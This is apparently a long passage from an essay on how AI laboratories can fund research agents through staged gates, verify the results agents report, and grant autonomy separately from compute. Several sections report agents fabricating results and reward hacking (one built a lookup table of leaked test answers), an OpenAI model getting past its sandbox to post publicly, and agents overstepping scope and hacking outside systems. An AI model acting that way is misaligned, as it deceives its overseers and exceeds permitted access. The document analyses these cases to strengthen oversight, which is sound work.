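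Horizons also need frequent updating. Wijk, Lin and colleagues made a similar comparison in *RE-Bench* in 2024, but measured budgets in hours. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. The experts were slightly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents at 32 hours. Those agents used models that are now long out of date. If an agent keeps outperforming people however large the budget, it will have no horizon, and the laboratory will have to compare the cost of each further improvement with its value.

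### Better tests or more bets

A laboratory with spare compute can start more projects or improve the tests it uses to choose among them. Scannell and Bosley argue that drug companies have put too much effort into increasing the number of candidates they test. They define a test's predictive validity as the correlation between candidates' scores on the test and their results on the outcome that matters. In their model, when good candidates are rare, raising predictive validity by 0.1 can increase the share of good candidates among those promoted more than testing ten, or sometimes a hundred, times as many candidates.

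Scannell, Bosley and colleagues report in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that, in the search for antibiotics, researchers around 1930 found more useful drugs by testing a few hundred compounds in living animals than companies found around 2000 by testing some ten million against isolated molecular targets. The newer tests were far faster but much worse at predicting what would work in a patient.

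A better test has less of an advantage over testing more bets when good ideas are more common. In Scannell and Bosley's main examples, one candidate in 100 or one in 100,000 is good. Under their model, if 2% are good, as in the funnel, and the laboratory uses a test with a correlation of 0.5 to promote the best ten of 1,000 bets, about 20% of the promoted bets will be good. A correlation of 0.6 would raise this share to about 29%. Testing 10,000 bets and still promoting ten would raise it slightly more, to about 33%. But at 10 GPU-hours per test, the extra 9,000 bets would take 90,000 GPU-hours, more than the entire funnel, so improving the test is still likely to take less compute.

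One good test can also replace several poor ones. In an example from Scannell and Bosley, a tenth of candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. A company using one test with a correlation of 0.9 has to screen 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With two tests at 0.7 it has to screen 33, and with three at 0.6, 70.

Suppose that doubling stage 1 of the funnel to 20 GPU-hours would let gate one pass 90% of good ideas while still passing 10% of bad ones. The total would rise to 83,600 GPU-hours, and the laboratory would find 15.3 good ideas. Loosening gate one would yield the same number, but each extra good idea would take about 19,500 GPU-hours instead of 8,100.

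Running the optimizer on more random seeds makes the result on a tiny model more repeatable, but it doesn't make a tiny model behave like a large one. If the idea's benefit depends on model size, the laboratory should use the extra compute to run fewer seeds on a larger model, even though each result will be noisier.

Predictive validity is hard to measure in drug development. Scannell and colleagues explain that companies test in people only the candidates they promote, so they never learn how many of the rejects would have worked. Telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence would also take hundreds of candidates. An AI laboratory can measure predictive validity more easily because it can run its rejected bets at any time.

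### Auditing the bets that failed

To estimate how many good ideas a gate stops, a laboratory can promote a few randomly chosen ideas that failed it and count how many succeed. The choice has to be random because if researchers pick the failures they find most interesting, the results will mostly reflect their judgment rather than the gate's accuracy.

The funnel shows how many bets such an audit needs. The laboratory finds 13.6 good ideas per 1,000 bets and believes that gate one passes 80% of good ideas. If it does, four of the 886 bets that fail there are good ideas, or 0.45%. If gate one passed only 40%, agents would have to propose 40 good ideas per 1,000 bets for the laboratory to still find 13.6. Gate one would then stop 24 good ideas, about 2.7% of its failures.

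Suppose the laboratory randomly picks 13 ideas that failed gate one in each of ten rounds, 130 in total, and promotes them anyway. Each gets 200 GPU-hours and goes to gate two, and those that pass get a full test. Since gate two passes 85% of good ideas, the laboratory should expect 0.5 successes if gate one works as believed, and three if gate one passes only 40% of good ideas.

| Successes among 130 failed bets | Chance if gate one recognises 80% of good ideas | Chance if it recognises 40% |
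|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 5% |
| One | 30% | 15% |
| Two or more | 9% | 80% |

If none of the 130 succeeds, the laboratory can be fairly confident that gate one isn't as bad as 40%. If two or more succeed, it should loosen the gate or improve the test. A single success is weak evidence either way, so the laboratory should continue the audit.

The 130 bets would use 26,000 GPU-hours in stage 2, and about seven full tests would use another 14,000. Over ten rounds, this would add about 6% to the funnel's compute, and the laboratory would keep any good ideas it found. Detecting smaller faults takes larger samples. For example, the laboratory would need about 290 audited bets without a success to rule out a recognition rate of 60%.

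Near misses deserve extra attention. On the bell-curve assumption, two of the four good ideas that gate one stops are among the 100 bets just below its threshold, and the other two are among the remaining 786 failures. An audited near miss is therefore about eight times as likely to succeed as any other audited failure. The laboratory can sample near misses more often if it records each bet's chance of selection and corrects for it when estimating the total.

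This audit can't find ideas that both gates wrongly reject. An optimizer that helps only in very large models would fail at stage 1 and, if promoted anyway, fail again at gate two. A few of the audited bets should therefore skip gate two and go straight to a full test, at 2,000 GPU-hours each. When a full test costs millions of dollars, even one such audit may be too expensive, in which case the laboratory has to rely on smaller pilots.

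Whoever judges the final results shouldn't know which ideas came from the audit. A reviewer who knows that an idea already failed the gate may look harder for reasons to reject it, which would make the gate look better than it is.

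## Verifying the result that opens a gate

Agents sometimes report scores that don't come from a real experiment, although the funnel's arithmetic assumed that every score reaching a gate did. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had the coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out ten machine-learning projects. In eight of them, it reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data. Usually, the code had crashed and the agent had generated plausible numbers to replace the missing results, even when instructed not to.

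Ten projects is a small sample and the model is old, but some newer agents still misreport results in most of their papers. Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem, because reproducing a run also requires its random seeds or execution traces. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 research systems and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release seeds or traces, a difference it calls the verification gap. Nine of the systems use their own results to choose the next step, and an outside measurement guides the choice in only one, a materials-research system older than language-model agents. These counts are approximate, since a second coder, who read only the abstracts of ten systems, agreed with the first on 90% of labels for released materials but only 50% for autonomy.

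### From submission to decision

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that conferences review research by running it. The reviewing system would build the software environment, rerun the experiments, audit the code and match each claim to its evidence. A gate can use a similar procedure. The costs below are for gate one of the optimizer example, where a run costs $4.

| Step | What it catches | Cost at gate one |
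|---|---|---|
| Freeze the code and the claim | Targets or code that change during the check | Almost nothing |
| Delete the agent's reported numbers | Invented results, and scripts that print a saved answer | Almost nothing |
| Rerun on a clean machine | Results that depend on leftover files or unrecorded changes | $8, for one run each of the new and old optimizers |
| Test on data the agent never saw | Tuning to the test, or leaks from it | Little compute, but someone must hold data back in advance |
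| Repeat with new random seeds | Luck | $24, for three more pairs of runs |
| Inspect the code for shortcuts | Cheating that also works on a clean machine | About $1 for an AI reader |
| Record the decision | Repeated submissions, and agents whose claims rarely hold up | Almost nothing |

The frozen claim should name the measurement, the threshold, the baseline and the number of variants the agent tried. The baseline matters because agents often choose weak ones. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 computer-science papers in a test setting called ResearchArena. All three tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their own papers discussed newer ones. In 24% of the papers, the experiments departed from the plan, for example by leaving out a planned baseline.

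Deleting the reported numbers leaves the checker with an empty results folder, so a script that only reads an old score from a file has nothing to read. It also helps if the checker doesn't know what the agent claimed, since someone who expects a 7% saving may stop looking for errors once their own result is close to that. The launcher can keep a sealed copy of the claim for comparison afterwards.

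The clean machine holds only the frozen files, as in Kanke's rTaste study. When a full rerun is too expensive, the checker can load a copy of the model saved partway through training and replay one randomly chosen stretch. Replaying 5% of the $129,000 run in stage 3 would cost about $6,500. The replay can show that the recorded training happened, but not that a fresh run would end in the same place.

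Testing on unseen data exposes agents that have learned to pass the test without learning the task. *BaitBench* (2026) contains three machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. An agent that uses a shortcut scores higher on the public test, but its performance collapses on data the experimenters held back.

### Hidden scores and noisy ones

Hiding the test data can also fix a problem that looks like overfitting. Some earlier research agents improved for several hours and then got worse, and researchers thought the agents were fitting their solutions too closely to the data used to score them. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on 30 data-science competitions, using a research agent built at Meta.

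When the agent chose its own data splits and reported its own scores, its progress stalled after the first day. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then fixed the split in advance, with 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for scoring each attempt and 10% for choosing the final solution. A separate container calculated the scores, and the agent never saw the answers. With these changes, the agent kept improving for all 72 hours. They reported a benefit of 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, though their results table implies slightly larger gains.

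The agent's results on separate test data rose over time, when they should have fallen if it had been memorising the 10% that scored its attempts. Using the untouched 10% to choose the final solution also made little difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore blame noise. When every attempt gets a new random split, a mediocre solution can score best because its split was easy, and later attempts then build on it. They caution that real overfitting could still appear with more compute. Their protocol fixed the split, hid the answers and took scoring away from the agent all at once, so the comparison can't show how much each change helped.

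A laboratory should score every bet at a gate on the same hidden data. It should also replace that data occasionally, because an agent learns a little about the data from each score it receives.

### Reading the code

Hiding test data from an agent doesn't help if the answers are on the internet. On a separate set of 20 research tasks, the AIRA2 agent beat the best published result on 11. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues read the code, they found only six of the 11 free of integrity problems. On a financial question-answering task, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, found the test answers and built a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a previous best of 0.78. Cutting off network access during the clean rerun would not have exposed the lookup table if the frozen files included it, so someone had to read the code.

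Reward hacking is getting a higher score without the improvement that the score is supposed to measure. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), agents hard-code answers to the tests that check their work or exploit the tests themselves, sometimes against instructions. The overview also cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. Checkers should read that reasoning when they have it, but an agent may have hacked the reward even if they find no such rationale.

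Reading everything takes a long time. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) collected 169 records of agents working on research tasks. The median record had over a million characters and 264 commands, and the median number of hacked commands was one. At 250 words a minute, a person would take about 12 hours to read such a record, which would cost $1,800 at $150 an hour. An AI model could read it for a little over $1, assuming a price of $5 per million tokens. For the optimizer, a person could read just the changed lines in a few minutes but would miss a shortcut elsewhere in the files.

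Checking only surprisingly good results saves effort but understates how often an agent tries to cheat. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that METR first inspected unusually high scores by OpenAI's o3. In three groups of tasks where it found hacking, it then inspected every run and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed. A failed hack doesn't cause a false pass, but it is a reason to check the agent's next claim more carefully. METR also used another model to flag suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms, so a flagged result should go to a person rather than stop the bet.

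The order of the steps can depend on their costs. If a rerun costs $600 and an AI reading costs $1, the laboratory should do the AI reading first.

### Luck and the best of a hundred

An honestly reported result can also be wrong. If agents test 1,000 worthless bets, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 50 will pass. If a checker then independently repeats those 50 tests with the same 5% chance, only about two or three will pass again.

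The funnel had 20 good bets in every 1,000. If the test passes 80% of good bets, 16 of them get through along with 49 of the 980 worthless ones, so only a quarter of the passes are real. Repeating the test on just those 65 bets leaves about 13 good ones and two or three worthless ones, which raises the share of passes that are real to 84%. The repeat also wrongly stops about three more good bets.

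Repeating the experiment rules out only luck. If the code leaks the answers, every seed will produce the same false gain, and more repeats will make the wrong result look more certain.

Chance inflates a result more when it is the best of many attempts. If results differ only by chance, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Suppose the saving measured in one pair of optimizer runs varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An agent that tries 100 optimizers that save nothing, once each, should expect the best one to show a saving of about 5%, which is the milestone for stage 1.

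Retesting the winning optimizer with new seeds removes the inflation, because the new runs weren't used to choose it. Averaging four new pairs also cuts the standard deviation to 1 point. A worthless optimizer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of showing a 5% saving at that precision. An optimizer with a true saving of 7% passes 98% of the time, but one with a true saving of 5.5% fails about three times in ten, so a gate should allow a repeat test when a result falls just below the threshold.

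The drop from 7% to 5.5% in the original optimizer example is normal for the best of many variants and isn't evidence of dishonesty. If an agent's claimed results repeatedly drop by more than its logged number of tries can explain, it may not be logging all of its tries.

Resubmission also raises the chance that a worthless bet passes by luck. With a new 5% chance at every attempt, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. One remedy is to halve the allowed chance of a lucky pass at each attempt, starting with 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on. The total chance then stays below 5%, however many times the agent resubmits.

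### Looking before the experiment ends

An agent can also get a false result by checking an experiment repeatedly and stopping when the result is favorable. Suppose it plans 20 pairs of runs to compare two equally good optimizers. It tests for a difference after every four pairs, at the 5% level, and stops as soon as it finds one. It will report a difference about 14% of the time with these five tests, and about 19% of the time with ten.

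The statistician Stuart Pocock devised a simple correction for medical trials that uses the same stricter significance level at every look. With five equally spaced looks, a level of 1.58% each time keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. With this correction, the agent would have to plan for about 25 pairs instead of 20 to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same real difference, although it could often stop early if the difference was real.

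The frozen claim should state how many times the agent will check the results, and each check has to add new, independent runs. Checking one training run every minute doesn't count, because an optimizer that got a lucky start may stay ahead for hours.

Agents can still drop a bet early because it looks bad. This creates no extra false passes, only a risk of false stops.

### How often submitted claims are false

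ResearchArena shows how much a reviewer misses by reading only the paper. Zhang, Wang and colleagues first gave the papers to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads only the text. It gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above the 5.42 it gave human submissions to ICLR. Three AI agents then reviewed each paper with read-only access to the code and logs, so they couldn't alter the evidence. Finally, two of the researchers inspected every paper and its files.

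| Agent | Score, paper alone | Score, paper and files | Results or settings don't match the files | Too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% |

Different reviewers produced the two sets of scores, so some of the drop may come from harsher reviewers rather than from seeing the files. The mismatches between papers and logs are stronger evidence because a person can check the numbers directly. About 44 of the 117 papers (38%) had at least one mismatch. Kimi Code invented some results and reported baselines it had never run. It also took 4.1 hours per paper, compared with 13.0 for Claude Code, so a launcher that compares the claimed experiments with the compute used could have caught some of this without extra work.

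Codex rarely misreported anything, but 41% of its papers had too little evidence, often because they described a small pilot. A gate that checks only whether the numbers are accurate would pass these papers. It also has to check whether the experiment was large enough to support the claim.

The paper-only reviewer would make a poor gate even for human research. It gave no verdicts, so Zhang and colleagues judged from its reviews which papers it favoured. By their reading, it favoured 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those that ICLR had rejected. As a gate, it would multiply the ratio of good papers to bad ones by about 1.5, while gate one of the funnel multiplied the ratio of good bets to bad ones by 8.

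Rates of reward hacking vary even more. Across 17 models, *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found rates of spontaneous reward hacking of 30.5% on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% on kernels, the small programs that run on GPUs. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reported much higher rates on kernels. The rate was 39% for an agent that people had designed. For an agent that rewrote its own software, it fell from 55% in the first version to 32% in a later one, although the process selected versions only by their scores. Because rates differ this much on similar tasks, a laboratory has to audit a sample of its own agents' work instead of relying on a rate from another study.

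### How much checking a budget deserves

Suppose a laboratory finds that 30% of submitted claims are false and that its check catches 90% of the false ones. Passing gate one in the optimizer example releases $580, so the check prevents an average of $157 of waste per claim. That justifies the automated procedure, which costs about $33, but not having a person read the whole record, which costs $1,800.

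Passing gate two releases $129,000, and the same check would prevent about $34,800 of waste per claim there. Four new pairs of day-long runs would cost $4,600 and 12 hours of a person's reading would cost $1,800, which together is 5% of the budget released. Both calculations leave out the good ideas that a check wrongly rejects. This omission matters more if the check raises many false alarms.

Finishing a bet within the small-bet allowance releases no further money, so the weekly random sample is enough to check these bets. A laboratory should still send a few randomly chosen claims at gate one through the full gate-two procedure to learn what the less thorough check misses.

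### Who writes the test

Verification also fails if the test measures the wrong thing. The agent that gains from a bet shouldn't write the test for it, just as ARPA-E's battery teams didn't set their own targets. A person could write every test, but that would soon become another bottleneck. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether other agents could write the tests.

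Zhang, Xu and colleagues asked nine AI models to build short tests that would rank language models the way 14 established benchmarks do. Each had three hours, $100 for its own thinking and $100 for trial runs. It could try its test on four language models and see how they had scored on six of the benchmarks. After it submitted the test, nobody could change the test's questions, grading code or weights. The researchers then ran each test on those four models and nine hidden ones, and compared the results with all 14 benchmarks, including eight they had also kept hidden.

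The best agent-built test ordered about 75% of model pairs the same way the benchmarks did. Guessing would give 50%, and disagreements among the benchmarks limit the highest possible score to 91%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, drawing 120 tasks at random from public sources using quotas that people had set. This sample matched the benchmarks on 68% of pairs, and only four of the eight complete agent-built tests did better.

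Sealing some of the models and benchmarks changed which test came out best. The test by Fable 5.1 matched scores on the visible benchmarks most closely, but a test by Grok 4.7 did best on the hidden ones. Grok had adjusted its test's weights to fit the few models it could see, so six of its 20 questions on professional work carried almost all the weight. Equal weights would have matched the benchmarks' scores better.

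Each AI model built only one test, so the ranking of the nine models could easily change in another trial. A test that puts a quarter of pairs in the wrong order is too inaccurate to use for releasing a large budget, especially since a gate often has to separate close candidates. Agents can still draft tests, but the laboratory should choose among the drafts by trying them on past bets whose final results it knows but the drafting agents don't. It should include a simple human-designed test in the comparison.

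### Checkers with the same blind spots

A clear advantage of AI checkers is that they will read the files. In MLR-Bench, the human reviewers mostly read the papers and caught invented results when a number looked impossible, such as a score of 0.65 for random guessing, which should score about 0.5. The AI judges could inspect the code and logs, and they caught more cases.

But in the same study, one of the two judges was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that had run the experiments, and it scored them significantly higher than the other judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did. It may be a lenient judge in general, or it may miss mistakes that it would make itself. In ResearchArena, the three agents that reviewed each paper included the one that had written it, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues concluded that the AI reviewers were too generous to AI papers even when they could see the files. For example, the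 AI reviewers gave credit for honesty about negative results, which human reviewers wouldn't count as a strength.

Shared blind spots limit how much extra checkers help. Suppose one AI checker misses 20% of faults. A second checker with unrelated weaknesses would reduce this to 4%. But if half of the missed faults, or 10% of all faults, are invisible to every model in the first checker's family, two checkers from that family would still miss 11%, and ten would miss 10%.

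Using a model from another company as the checker may help, but it may share the agent's weaknesses because companies train their models on much of the same text. Ordinary software has different weaknesses. It can compare file fingerprints, list every file a run opened, and flag a run that finished too quickly to have trained anything. The checker should also see the code before the agent's explanation, so that a persuasive explanation doesn't influence what it looks for.

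The laboratory can measure how well its checkers work by planting faults, as Kanke did with the rTaste auditors. The faults should come from real incidents, including ones that only a person noticed. If models also generate the faults, these will tend to be the kinds that models can find.

### Research without a score

Even a perfect verification procedure would favour research with measurable results. A better optimizer saves a measurable share of training steps. A new explanation of how language models store facts might be worth more, but it has no obvious score to reproduce. If both have to pass the same gates, compute will shift toward optimizer research, and agents that learn from past decisions will stop proposing explanations. *Autonomous Research Agents* finds a similar imbalance in current systems, whose checks are strongest for coding and running experiments and weakest for judging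 whether a hypothesis is new or a conclusion is right.

A panel of experts could decide whether to open the gate when no metric can be used. They would be judging finished work, which is easier than judging a proposal. Three reviews at $50 each cost $150, which is little when thousands of dollars are at stake. But experts often disagree about which research is worthwhile, as Baig and colleagues found. They may also prefer familiar ideas and fluent writing, and agents can produce as much fluent writing as a panel will read. A panel that reads only the paper will miss the fabricated results that ResearchArena exposed, so the work should go through the mechanical checks before it reaches the experts.

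Another way to verify a finding is to test whether it helps people or models predict later results. Suppose an agent claims to know where a language model stores facts about cities. Someone else designs 150 small experiments, each of which switches off part of the model, and asks two groups of forecasters whether the model will still answer a question correctly. Only one group reads the agent's explanation. If that group gets 75% right and the other gets 60%, the explanation is probably at least partly right. About 150 experiments would be enough to detect a difference of that size 80% of the time, and at $3 each they would cost $450.

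This test rewards understanding and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of whether the work is impressive. The experiments still need careful design, because an agent that chose them could pick cases where its explanation is obviously right. The explanation might also help only because it contains useful data, such as a table of past results that anyone could have compiled, so the second group should get the same data without the explanation.

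Some valuable research would still fail to pass a gate. A new way to frame a problem may yield no predictions until other researchers have worked with it for a year. A laboratory can reserve a fixed share of its compute for such work, so that it doesn't have to compete with work on optimizers at every gate. Experts would still have to choose what goes into the reserve, and agents would have a reason to describe weak projects as too deep to measure. A time limit on each grant would at least cap the compute it could waste.

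## Extending autonomy separately from compute

A verified result is a good reason to give an idea more compute, but weak evidence that the agent should be allowed to work for days without review. In the optimizer example, the spending limit and the permissions rose together at every gate, but a laboratory can raise either one alone. A person could launch the $129,000 run for an agent that is not allowed to start jobs. Another agent could spend two weeks on a literature survey, reading the web unattended and using almost no GPU time.

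### Six permissions and five levels

Autonomy includes at least six permissions with different risks. More hours without review give an agent longer to do damage before anyone notices. Network access puts people outside the laboratory at risk. An agent that can launch jobs can crowd out other people's work on the cluster, and one that directs other agents can repeat a mistake many times. Choosing the question and dividing a budget mostly put the research itself at risk, since an agent could obey every rule and still spend months on something useless.

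The amounts in this example ladder are guesses that a laboratory would have to adjust.

| Permission | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time without review | None: a person starts each run | 1 hour | 12 hours | 3 days | 2 weeks |
| Network access | None | None | Stored copies of papers and software | Reading approved sites | Reading the open web |
| Launching jobs | None | One machine, in the sandbox | One machine, in the sandbox | Shared cluster | Shared cluster |
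| Directing other agents | None | None | 4 helpers | 20 helpers | 100 helpers |
| Choosing the question | None | Ideas on an assigned problem | Ideas on an assigned problem | Questions within a project | New projects, with a person's consent |
| Dividing a budget | None | None | Among variants of one bet | Among the runs of one bet | Among several bets |

The three stages of the optimizer example correspond roughly to levels 2, 3 and 4. The small-bet allowance bans contact with outside systems. A larger budget never lifts that ban, but levels 4 and 5 relax it to allow reading. No level allows an agent to use other people's credentials, change the limits or the logs, or release anything to users.

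A helper should work at or below the level of the agent that directs it. Otherwise, an agent at level 3 could get onto the shared cluster by asking a level 4 helper to launch its job. Any breach by a helper should count against the agent that directs it.

A laboratory can grant part of a level at a time. In MLS-Bench, agents generally did worse when they divided their own compute, so a laboratory might let a well-behaved agent use the cluster but still decide how to divide the agent's compute budget.

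### Two published scales

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or is about to do something consequential. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency stop but can't otherwise change what the agent does.

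Level 1 of the example ladder is close to the operator role, and level 5 is close to the approver role. The ladder has no observer level because a laboratory acting as an observer could stop an agent but not correct it.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every action. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that runs for days unsupervised but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. The ladder includes both because both affect how much harm an agent can do.

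*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rates how much of a research task AI does, from 0 (none of it) to 5 (all of it, with little or no human involvement). At level 4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, and a person supervises. Anthropic uses this scale for its R&D Automation Index. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude had reached level 4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

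Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that an AI system at level 5 would identify a problem, decide what work to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution without people. Anthropic reports no area of its research at that level, which suggests that people still help choose the questions, though the index doesn't show who divides the compute.

The index describes how a company uses its agents, not what it permits them to do. An agent that completes a half-hour task in a sealed sandbox could score a 4 on Epoch's index while being permitted only level 2 autonomy on the ladder. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) recommends that capability assessments inform an agent's permitted level but not determine it. But most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), so a laboratory will need its own records of how its agents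 behave.

Until it has such records, a laboratory shouldn't simply give an agent the same permissions as an employee. An employee with access to the cluster might submit ten jobs a day, while an agent with the same access could submit thousands.

### A good result from a disobedient agent

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that produced a useful result and broke its instructions in the same run. While working on the NanoGPT speedrun contest, it found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to a model during training. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service, but the contest's instructions ask for a public submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions and got past its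 sandbox restrictions to do so.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the idea. Six successive record submissions cite it.

If an agent ignores its limits but produces a good optimizer that also works for other people, the laboratory should give the optimizer more compute and the agent less autonomy. A laboratory that used a single set of stages for both compute and autonomy would have to either fund an agent that ignores its limits or drop a good optimizer.

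A verified result is evidence about an idea and stays valid if another agent takes over the same code, whereas a record of good conduct is evidence about a particular model with particular instructions, tools and surroundings. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. An outside body would issue a certificate after testing the agent, and the developer would have to renew it whenever the agent's specifications or environment changed. Small changes could go through a faster review.

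OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows why a new model shouldn't inherit its predecessor's autonomy level. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, but Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed in late September that it would not. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It was also more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI calls this second problem "scope authorization".

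A scheme that granted autonomy based on capability would have given GPT-6.1 Astra more autonomy. The model's dishonesty also means that a laboratory has to build an agent's conduct record from logs the agent can't edit, rather than from the agent's own reports.

### The case for a single ladder

The best argument for raising compute and autonomy together is that large projects need long stretches of unattended work. A week-long run can crash at three in the morning, and 256 idle GPUs cost $768 an hour. If the agent is not allowed to restart the job and nobody looks for eight hours, the laboratory loses about $6,100. A large project also involves hundreds of small decisions between runs, and an agent that had to wait for approval each time could take months instead of weeks. A single ladder for both is also simpler to operate, so staff are less likely to set a permission wrongly.

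But supervision costs little compared with a large run. If a person spends ten minutes every hour checking on the $129,000 run for a week, the checks cost $4,200, or about 3% of the compute cost. The same checks on the one-day run in stage 2 would cost $600, slightly more than the run itself. Cheap experiments therefore benefit most from running unattended, and many can run in a sandbox where the agent can do little harm.

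Gating compute and autonomy separately doesn't have to delay a promising project. If the project passes its compute gate but the agent hasn't earned the permissions for the next stage, a person can launch and restart the jobs, or an agent with a better record can take over. The laboratory should pause the project only if neither is available.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in a fraction p of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that n runs in a row are all clean is

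(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest plausible rate after n clean runs, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 runs without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the agent's violation rate is 1%, so the record is still consistent with about 100 violations in the next 10,000 runs. Lowering the bound to one violation in 10,000 runs would require a total of 30,000 clean runs. If 200 copies of the agent each completed 20 runs a week, that would take seven and a half weeks.

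Repeated tasks make the bound too low. If the 300 runs were 30 repeats of ten tasks, and the agent's behavior depended only on the task, the laboratory would have only ten independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 26% of tasks. Missed violations also make the bound too low. If the monitor detects only half of them, the upper bound after 300 apparently clean runs is 2%.

The length of the runs matters even more. Suppose the 300 trials each lasted an hour, and an agent is equally likely to break a rule in any hour. The trials can't rule out a rate of 1% per hour. At that rate, the chance of at least one violation is about 11% over a 12-hour night and 97% over two weeks. A record from level 2 therefore provides almost no guarantee for level 5, even if the agent behaves no worse over time.

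An agent may well behave worse on long runs than in short trials. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. The speedrun model needed an hour to get past its sandbox, so it could have passed any number of half-hour trials without a violation.

Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, and its monitor blocked about one in 47,000, according to Raj. The median research record in *Aligning Autoresearch* contained 264 commands. If each command were one decision and the blocks were spread evenly, about one in 180 runs of that length would include a blocked action. The true violation rate could be higher or lower than the block rate, because the monitor can miss violations and some blocks can be false alarms.

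### New temptations at the next level

The 3/n bound applies only to future runs that resemble the trials, and promoting an agent changes its runs by design. An agent without network access can't misuse a network, so 30,000 clean runs in a sandbox are no evidence of how it would use one. An agent running a ten-minute experiment has little to gain from taking someone else's GPUs, but one with a week-long project and a full cluster may gain a lot.

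OpenAI's long-horizon model shows how a new ability can have the same effect as a new permission. When the sandbox blocked earlier models, they usually stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one incident, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught this behaviour. The company noticed it only because the model's use was limited and monitored, and then paused internal access.

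Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole run and can pause it. Judging the whole run matters because individually acceptable actions can together lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI also gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI tested these safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity, including an unsuccessful attempt to reach other employees' machines without a good reason. The company then restored limited access. In its July account, it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

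This is the right order of events for an autonomy ladder, but the evidence for the restoration is thin. OpenAI did not report how many replays or clean runs there were, so nobody outside the company can calculate a bound. The company also decided which misses were minor. Mint also reports that hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face that summer during a cybersecurity test. A laboratory needs to apply its permissions to every internal agent, including those in tests and those it never plans to release.

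Before granting the next level of autonomy, a laboratory can gather evidence by letting the agent draft actions that it can't yet carry out. An agent at level 3, for example, could write the exact commands for a job on the shared cluster. A person would check each draft and launch the job if it stayed within the rules. After 300 acceptable drafts from varied projects, the laboratory would have a 1% upper bound on how often the agent makes unacceptable decisions of the kind that level 4 involves.

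An agent that knows a person will check its drafts may behave better than it would alone, so the laboratory should grant the new permission in small amounts at first. It could allow one unsupervised cluster job a day, on at most eight GPUs, and read every log for a month.

Feng and colleagues suggest a different trial, called an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives it progressively more help until it reaches the target. The amount of help it needed determines its level. This is a good way to find out whether an agent can manage without people, but an agent that ignores its instructions may still need no help, and the speedrun model would have done very well on this test.

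### When an agent loses its level

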